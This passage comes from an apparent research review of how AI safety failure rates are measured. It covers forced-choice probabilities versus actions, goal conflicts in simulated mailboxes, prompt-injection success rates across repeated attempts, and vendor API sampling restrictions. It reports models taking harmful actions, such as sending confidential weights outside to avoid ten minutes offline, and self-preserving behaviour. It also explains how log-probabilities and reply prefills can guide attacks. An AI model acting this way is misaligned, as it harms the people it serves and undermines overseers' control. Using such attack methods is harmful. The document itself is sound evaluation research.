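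Testers can remove most of this mismatch by fixing where the answer begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ended each prompt with "Answer:", read the logits there, and then let the model continue under greedy decoding. Across 13 versions of open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the letter the model wrote matched the one the logits favored at least 98.5% of the time. The exceptions were two models without chat training, which sometimes wrote no letter.

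This agreement is nearly automatic, because greedy decoding outputs the most probable answer letter unless some other token is more probable. The result shows that these models follow the answer format, but not that they would act on their answers.

A large margin may not mean a firm choice. In the same study, the researchers objected to models' answers and named a different option. Most chat-trained models gave up answers with large margins about as often as answers with small ones.

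Asking for a letter can also suppress the refusal that a safety test is meant to detect. Epifantsev and colleagues studied questions about hazardous knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B refused in at least six of ten open-ended samples but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. When the prompt showed the options but did not demand a letter, the first token of a refusal had a probability of about 0.5. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05. Correct multiple-choice answers did not predict whether the model would refuse the open question. A correct letter on this benchmark is therefore evidence that the model has the knowledge, but little evidence of whether it would provide it when asked openly. The study covered two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama and Qwen3-8B, and its evidence on the internal cause is much stronger for Llama.

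Forced choices affect written answers too. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that many gave more harmful answers when the question left no room to refuse. Adding an explicit option to refuse greatly reduced the harm in several of the more capable models. A two-token reading should therefore always include refusal as an option.

No simple correction converts multiple-choice results into open-ended ones. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five recent models the same questions in both formats. Open-ended answers scored 19.6 percentage points better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 4.8 points better on a test of social bias, but 9.2 points worse on a general knowledge test. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open-ended ones, so the difference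 in scoring may explain part of each gap. In a sample of 50 cases from *Survive at All Costs* (2026), by contrast, five models took risky self-preserving actions at similar rates with and without listed choices.

### From an inserted answer to an action

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, directly tested whether a model's choice of answer letter carries over to its actions. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts where the model can preserve its goal only by doing the harm. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms range from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch. All the results are for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

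The margins varied in a sensible way, with more important goals moving the model towards harm and more severe harms moving it towards refusal. The researchers scored goals for importance and harms for severity by having the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other. A formula that added the effects of the two scores explained 56% of the variation in margins across conflicts it had not been fitted to.

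To connect the margins to actions, Jaipersaud and Creager used a test with two stages:

1. The model gets the forced-choice question, and the researchers insert one of the two letters as its answer.
2. The model then gets two tools, one that carries out the harm and one that declines, and must call one of them.

Inserting the letter shows what follows even a choice that the model would almost never make. After an inserted harmful answer, the model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses, or about 98%. After an inserted refusal, it did so in 71 of 2,520, or about 3%. If w is the probability that the model picks the harmful letter, the fitted chance of a harmful action is

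0.034 × (1 − w) + 0.981 × w.

This formula closely predicted what happened when the model picked its own letter. Letting the two constants vary between conflicts improved the predictions only slightly.

Under the formula, very small values of w also reveal little about how often the model acts harmfully. The harmful-action rate is 3.5% at w = 0.001 and 3.4% at w = 0.000001, because nearly all of the risk at these values comes from the model choosing refusal and then acting harmfully anyway. A tester who took a one-in-a-million probability on the answer letter as the rate of harmful tool calls would understate that rate by a factor of more than 30,000. Answer-token probabilities can measure risks too rare for sampling to detect, but this advantage largely disappears once the model has to act, unless these mismatches fall mainly on conflicts where harm was already likely.

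The 98% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the inserted answer is still in the model's context when it acts, and the two tools correspond to the two options. The instructions also describe the earlier answer as fixed, although they later allow the model to reconsider. The experiment shows that the model acts consistently with an answer it appears to have just given. To learn whether the reading predicts what the model would do unprompted, a tester has to leave out the earlier question.

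### The same conflicts in scenarios

Jaipersaud and Creager did this for 94 of the conflicts by placing each in a short fictional scenario. The model still chose between two letters in one version, but described its next step in a sentence in another and called one of five tools in a third. The average harmful rate was 0.375 by answer token, 0.478 in free text and 0.738 by tool call, so it was about twice as high for tool calls as for letters.

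Answer-token probabilities can differ greatly from what a model does. In one conflict, the model's goal is to avoid ten minutes offline, and the harm is sending confidential model weights to an outsider. The letter for the harmful action had an average probability of 0.84 in the original short question, but below 0.001 in the scenario for all ten versions of the prompt. Yet when the model answered the same scenario in words, it chose the harmful action in ten out of ten samples, as it did in ten out of ten tool calls.

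It is unclear why the letters gave such a different result. The forced choice describes the action as a transfer to an unauthorized party, while in free text the model could propose sending a file without calling it unauthorized. But the short question uses the same description and still produced 0.84, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. The tool-call prompt also differed in content as well as format. It listed identifiers for people and files and included a line about how the test counts attempts at harm, which might have influenced the model.

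Adding a scenario shifted the answer-token readings by a large and fairly constant amount. The fitted line is

margin in the scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin in the short question.

A conflict with even odds in the short question therefore has odds of about one in 1,900 in the scenario. The short questions predicted the order of the conflicts better than their probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Like the tree sums in the previous section, short forced choices may be more useful for deciding which cases to test first than for estimating how often those cases cause harm.

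### Reaching a decision and choosing harm

A forced choice requires a decision, but an agent can also hand the problem to someone else, find a harmless solution or overlook the conflict entirely. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the harmful-action rate into two factors:

harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

Here a decision means either committing to the harmful action or refusing it and accepting the loss of the goal. Suppose two models each act harmfully in 3 of 100 runs. Model A reaches a decision every time and refuses in the other 97 runs. Model B reaches a decision in only five runs and chooses harm in three of them. If a later version of B always reached a decision and chose harm in the same share of decisions, its harmful rate would rise from 3% to 60%. Model A's rate couldn't rise this way because it already reaches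 a decision in every run.

The researchers applied the split to the scenarios and to three simulated mailboxes, where the model uses tools over several turns. In the first mailbox, the messages are already open and a note describes the harmful action as the only way to save the goal. The second omits the note, so the model must infer this. In the third, the model must also find and open the messages. Each mailbox had 1,880 runs.

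| Setting | Reached a decision | Harmful share of decisions | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, answer token | 1 (forced) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Scenario, free text | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| Scenario, tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Mailbox, messages open | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

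In the last setting, 84% of runs reached no decision. Of the 1,880 runs, about 52 ended in harm and 245 in refusal. In one published run, the model listed the inbox, opened a single irrelevant message and reported that nothing needed doing. The harmful rate of 2.8% is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would refuse once it understood the conflict. If the model had always reached a decision and chosen harm as often as it did in the decided runs, the rate would have been 17.6%. This estimate is rough because 25 of the 94 conflicts never produced a decision.

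Jaipersaud and Creager attribute the low rate mostly to runs that never reached a decision. Between the first mailbox and the last, the share of runs reaching a decision fell by a factor of about five. Refusal also became more common among the remaining decisions, and the harmful share of decisions fell by a factor of more than three. This decline in the harmful share is less certain than the first decline to hold for other goals and harms.

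The "no decision" group includes runs in which the model asked someone else to decide or found a safe alternative, which may be the best outcome available, so the group isn't a measure of incompetence either. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that operate phones. On one group of tasks, a model never took the safe action or the unsafe one, because none of its outputs did anything useful. Splitting the undecided runs into safe alternatives, requests for help and failures to notice would make the mailbox result easier to interpret.

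A test without a forced choice needs a judge to label the model's responses. One of the two researchers labelled 30 mailbox runs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 25. They agreed on all 10 runs with unopened messages but only 6 of the 10 with open messages and without the note. In three of the five disagreements, the judge had counted a polite request as a threat, so the 0.254 may be somewhat too high.

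### Option order and wording

Models can favour a letter or a position regardless of what the option says. When Wang and colleagues included an example that ended in "Answer: C", C had the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time in the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, the written answers were also more consistent when the options were reordered. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions, except in a model whose first token already matched its text. For that model, both methods were about equally robust.

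Jaipersaud and Creager asked each short question in five wordings and both option orders, then averaged the results. Averaging over both orders cancels out a model's preference for one letter, but it can also hide that preference. A model that always picks A gets an average harm probability of 50%, the same as a model that is undecided. Testers should report the result for each order as well as the average.

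The method of averaging across the two orders can also change the estimated harm probability. If the margin is 6 in one order and −2 in the other, the average margin is 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88. Averaging the two probabilities, 0.998 and 0.12, gives 0.56, which is how often the model would choose harm if each order were equally common. The average margin is useful for comparing conflicts, but converting it to a probability can be misleading.

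### How far one model's results extend

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct dates from 2024, and nobody has yet shown that the 98% and 3% hold for other models. Newer work suggests that the link between choices and actions varies widely. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven more recent models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The choices were coherent enough to predict 94.4% of held-out answers. The researchers then promised the models a preferred or a less preferred outcome if their writing won a competition. Judges favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised their win rate to 76.8%. The experiment shows that consistent forced choices need not affect other behaviour, though it did not test whether a model would carry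 out a harmful choice.

Written refusals don't reliably carry over to tool calls either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models and found that a model still made the tool call for up to 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that seven open-weight models declined harmful requests in words after already issuing the tool call, at an overall rate of 33.6%.

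Longer tasks can raise or lower the harmful rate. *SayDo* (2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on controlling robots. When no safe alternative was available, the models acted unsafely in 18% of single-turn tests and 40% of tests where they controlled the robot step by step. In Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox tests, the harmful rate fell as the model had more to discover. The results probably differ because the mailbox agent often never found the conflict, while a robot working through a hazardous task is harder to keep away from the hazard.

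More capable models may be more predictable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' stated probabilities to predict their decisions, and found that more capable models behaved more coherently across settings. No one has tested whether this extends to harmful actions. Researchers could repeat the two-stage experiment on several current models, with a control group that is never asked the forced-choice question, to measure how much of the match comes from a model following its own earlier answer.

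Models that reason before answering pose a further problem, because the probability of an answer letter at the start of the output doesn't reflect the reasoning. A tester could read the probability after the reasoning instead, but it would then depend on which chain of reasoning the model had produced. If half of the chains led to a harm probability of 0.9 and half to 0.1, a single reading would give one of those two values rather than the average of 0.5. The tester would have to sample many chains to estimate that average, so the method would save much less computation.

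## What developers report and what outside testers can measure

Many of the methods described so far require the tester to control the model's settings and probabilities. For leading commercial models, readers have to rely on the developers' reports and on tests that outsiders run through the companies' paid services.

Readers need to know the decoding settings, the number of outputs per prompt and the rule for combining those outputs to interpret a published failure rate. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix all three, but some papers on new attacks omit their decoding settings.

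Developers report how they tested a new model, and what they found, in the system card that accompanies it. In Anthropic's cards, the most useful results for judging the effect of repeated attempts are those on prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them.

### Prompt injection by number of attempts

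The table gives success rates from Anthropic's system cards for three models. The last column shows what the rate would have been if every target had the same chance of failing on every attempt. A target is whatever the attacker repeatedly tries to break, such as one scenario with one harmful goal.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If all targets were equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
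| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |

For Opus 4.5, assuming that all targets are equally weak predicts roughly the right success rate at ten attempts but far too high a rate at 100. Under that assumption, the attack would have reached a 63.0% success rate after about 21 attempts instead of 100. For Opus 4.6, it would have reached 78.6% after eight attempts instead of 200. As with harmful requests, some targets are much weaker than others, and the weak ones fail early.

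If attempts on the same target are independent, an attack success rate of 4.7% at one attempt is compatible with a rate anywhere from 4.7% to 99% at 100 attempts. The upper limit doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from failures.

The three Opus 4.5 figures limit how the chance of failure could vary across targets. If 61% of the targets each have a 7.7% chance of failing per attempt and the other 39% never fail, the expected rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 33.6% and 61.0%, close to the published ones. A Beta distribution that matches the first two published figures predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, far above the actual 63.0%. The test therefore seems to have included a larger share of highly resistant targets than the Beta distribution implies.

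Three numbers are too few to tell whether those targets are immune. If they are, the attack success rate would stay near 61% however many attempts the attacker made. If the failure rate instead kept falling as a power law, at the pace seen between 10 and 100 attempts, the success rate would reach about 79% after 1,000 attempts.

The Opus 5 result is harder to extrapolate because the published attempts stop at 15. The two figures would fit a model in which about 3.3% of targets are vulnerable and each of those has a 6% chance of failing per attempt, so the rate would level off at 3.3%. A Beta distribution fits them equally well but gives about 5% at 100 attempts. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%.

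These figures don't show progress from one model to the next, because a single attempt is the only attempt count they share, and the Opus 4.6 test involved an agent using a graphical interface with its safeguards switched off.

### When 100 attempts produce a rate per attack

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in its Claude extension for Chrome, it published results from prompt injection tests. An automated attacker combined known injection techniques, adapted as it went, and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic tested four models without safeguards, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved ones.

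| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded, though Anthropic calls this a best-of-n attacker. Each percentage comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the attacker always used all 100 attempts per environment, there were only 22 to 32 environments, with 31 to 45 successful attacks among them. Those successes could all have occurred in one environment or been spread across all of them. If every attempt in every environment had the same 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in about 76% of environments.

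The improved safeguards clearly helped, cutting the attack success rate by a factor of five or more for every model. With the original safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 fell only from 8.0% to 7.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Attempts in the same environment probably resemble one another, so the results are less certain than thousands of attempts would suggest. Anthropic says that a 1% success rate is still a meaningful risk. Its announcement omits the sampling temperature and the share of environments that failed at least once, which would show how widespread that risk is.

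### Which settings the newest services accept

Outside testers could fill some of these gaps with their own experiments, but the largest companies have been removing the controls they need. Testers usually reach a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. For years, they could also set the temperature in each request.

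AI Beat (2026), a technology blog, reported that starting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k produced an error. For the newest models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out all three settings and notes that some values cause an error.

Amazon also hosts Claude models, and its documentation is more specific about allowed values. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, temperature must be unset or 1.0, top-p must be unset or at least 0.99 but below 1, and top-k is unavailable. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says top-p must be unset or exactly 0.99.

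Even a top-p of 0.99 could hide rare harmful answers, as other cut-offs do. If leaving top-p unset means no cut-off, a tester could run the same prompts with top-p at 0.99 and with it unset, but would need very large samples to see a difference.

OpenAI's rules on sampling settings and log-probabilities depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, supports neither custom temperature and top-p values nor log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to remove these settings from requests to any GPT-6 family model unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The November release notes for GPT-6.2 Astra don't mention any of these settings, so the restriction probably still applies.

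Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21 and released Gemini 4 Argon in October. In its migration guide, Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove all three settings, along with requests for more than one answer at a time and any prewritten opening for the model's reply.

Access to log-probabilities at Google depends on the interface. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes an option that returns log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. LossFunctionary pointed out in a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that the company's newer interface lacks this option. It is unclear whether the older option works with Gemini 4.

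The next table summarises the rules.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Log-probabilities | Can users turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Leave unset | Not offered | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Not supported | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Gemini 4 | Remove from requests | Missing from the newer interface | No |
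| Open-weight models run by the tester | Any value | All tokens | Depends on the model |

The three smaller GPT-6 models still allow some of the experiments in earlier sections. But a tester who turns reasoning off to read the probabilities is measuring a mode that many users never see. GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, reasons at medium effort by default, and its refusals may differ when reasoning is off.

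### The reasons developers give

Google Cloud says Gemini 3 models manage their own sampling "for optimal results", and it advises developers who want more predictable answers to write explicit rules into the system prompt. AI Beat reports that Anthropic considers sampling settings a poor way to control a model's behaviour and prompting a more reliable one.

These arguments are reasonable for people who build products. A high temperature can make text incoherent, as Howard and colleagues saw in Llama-3.1-8B, and errors have more chances to accumulate in a long chain of reasoning. But a written rule can't replace temperature in an experiment, because the rule changes the prompt, not the decoding.

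Someone apparently on Google's staff replied to LossFunctionary that Google had intentionally left out log-probabilities, simplifying the new interface to return the model's top output as "the single best answer". If the service samples, this description is misleading for a safety test, because the answer is only one of many the model could have produced.

None of these explanations mentions safety, although there is a safety argument for the restrictions as well.

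### Settings that a service silently ignores

An error message makes the restriction obvious, but some services accept a setting and ignore it. Schmalbach, a software developer, describes this behaviour in Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, also ignores all three settings for Claude Opus 4.7.

If a service ignores the temperature setting, a team running an old test script could report results "at temperature zero" that came from ordinary sampling. The team might then rely on one answer per prompt, assuming that greedy decoding would always give the same answer, although a second answer could be different. In a temperature sweep, all temperatures would give the same failure rate apart from chance, and the team might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's safety.

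Testers can check for this problem by sending a harmless prompt with many good answers, such as a request for a random word, a hundred times at each temperature. If the service applies the setting, the answers should be nearly identical at T = 0 and vary at T = 1. Short answers work best because rounding differences can make long answers diverge even under greedy decoding.

Users have had to work out some of OpenAI's rules by experiment. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three returned a server error when the user asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, so the behaviour seems to have changed.

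One participant in the thread also wrote that OpenAI's models had previously rejected any top-p value except 0.98, and suspected that newer models accept other values but ignore them. OpenAI does not confirm this in the thread. If this is true, the cut-off would make some rare failures impossible. That would make the product safer, but outside testers would learn less about how the model would behave under different settings.

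The log-probability of the chosen token alone can save a tester a lot of sampling. If a sampled refusal begins with a token that has a probability of 0.97, at most 3% of the model's answers can begin with a different token. To get a similar limit by counting, a tester would need about a hundred samples with no harmful answers. The two limits are not quite the same, because an answer can begin like a refusal and still turn harmful.

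### What outsiders can still count

Anyone with an account can still send a prompt many times and count the harmful answers. This estimates the probability of harm at the settings customers get, which is what matters most to them. Beyer and colleagues criticized safety tests for using greedy decoding, a setting few users encounter, and the restrictions now prevent testers from choosing it on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. If these services sample, as Amazon's required temperature of 1.0 suggests for Claude, a single answer is a random draw, so testers need many answers per prompt to get a repeatable result.

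Counting answers also works for models that reason before they answer. A tester who runs a two-option question a thousand times and counts how often the model picks each option is averaging over a thousand chains of reasoning.

Counting harmful answers is an unreasonably expensive way to measure very rare harm. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At 500 tokens per answer, sampling 300 answers to each of 100 requests would cost about $600. If none of the answers to a request were harmful, that sample would limit its estimated probability of harm to about 1%. Repeating Angell and colleagues' experiment, with 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, would cost about $63,000. Reasoning tokens are also billed as output, so 1,500 of them per answer would quadruple both costs.

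Stopping each answer early would save less than it does with older models. Howard and colleagues could detect most refusals after a few tokens, but on Fable 5.2 the reasoning comes first and counts towards the length limit, so a low limit can end the response before the answer starts. Testers of Gemini 4 can request only one answer at a time, so they also have to pay to resend the prompt for every sample.

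Importance sampling would require fewer samples, but it needs the probability that the original model assigns to texts written by a second model, which none of the restricted services provides. Testers also can't compute the lower bounds or the tree sums on these models, or read the probabilities of answer tokens directly.

Two other restrictions affect particular experiments. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 no longer let users write the beginning of the model's reply. Jones and colleagues' key-word measure assumes that the reply has already started in a harmful way, so outsiders can't test that weakness by supplying a harmful opening and sampling the rest. Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that force the model to use a tool, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction. In the second stage of Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, the model had to call one of two tools.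 A tester could still instruct Claude to call one, but would have to count the runs in which it called neither.

Anthropic runs safety classifiers alongside its newest models. When a classifier blocks a request, the response contains a refusal code and usually the policy area, whereas a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. This lets outsiders measure how many harmful requests each layer stops. If 1,000 attempts produce 900 classifier refusals, 99 written refusals and one harmful answer, the product's failure rate is 0.1%, but the model failed on 1% of the requests the classifier let through.

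This calculation is only correct if the same model produced all the answers. Developers can set Anthropic's service to automatically retry a declined request on another model. For Fable 5.2, the permitted replacements are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. A test with this feature on would mix the failures of different models, so testers should leave it off unless they want to measure the combined product.

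When a developer controls the sampling and doesn't publish its settings, outsiders also can't tell why a failure rate has changed. A drop from 2% to 1% could come from better safety training, a stricter classifier or a lower top-p, and only the developer can isolate the cause. The cause matters because someone who copies the model or runs it with other settings may not keep the classifier or the lower top-p.

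### Whether the restrictions make models safer

Removing the temperature setting takes one option away from attackers but probably provides little protection by itself. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues developed an attack that exploits decoding settings, but much of its success came from repeated attempts. The best-of-n attack also works at temperature zero.

The case for hiding log-probabilities is stronger. An attacker learns almost nothing from the text of a refusal, but one who also sees probabilities can tell that a change to the prompt has reduced the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.999 to 0.95, and can keep improving the prompt long before any attempt succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues' experiments with the TAP attack suggest that using probabilities to guide an attack in this way works. Probabilities also contain more information than text, which could help a competitor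 train a copy of the model.

The ban on writing the start of a model's reply also improves safety, because an attacker could otherwise supply a compliant opening and skip the point where the model is most likely to refuse.

These arguments support keeping the controls from the general public, but not from everyone. Developers already give vetted organisations special access to some models. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. But Anthropic's migration guide lists the same restrictions on sampling settings for Mythos as for Fable, so verified users can't adjust the temperature either.

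A developer could let approved safety testers vary the temperature and read log-probabilities on a fixed set of prompts, with a limit on the number of queries. It could also run the calculations itself and publish the results. For each harmful request, a table could give the estimated probability of a harmful response, the number of samples used and the settings customers receive. Attackers would learn little from the table if the developer withheld the exact wording of the prompts, though readers would have to trust the developer's choice of requests and the judge it used to classify responses as harmful.

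Without such access, outsiders can run the more detailed experiments only on open-weight models, where every setting is available. These experiments can show which testing methods work, and they measure the risks of the open-weight models, whose users can choose any temperature. But they can't establish the failure rate of a closed model with different training, hidden reasoning and separate safety classifiers.
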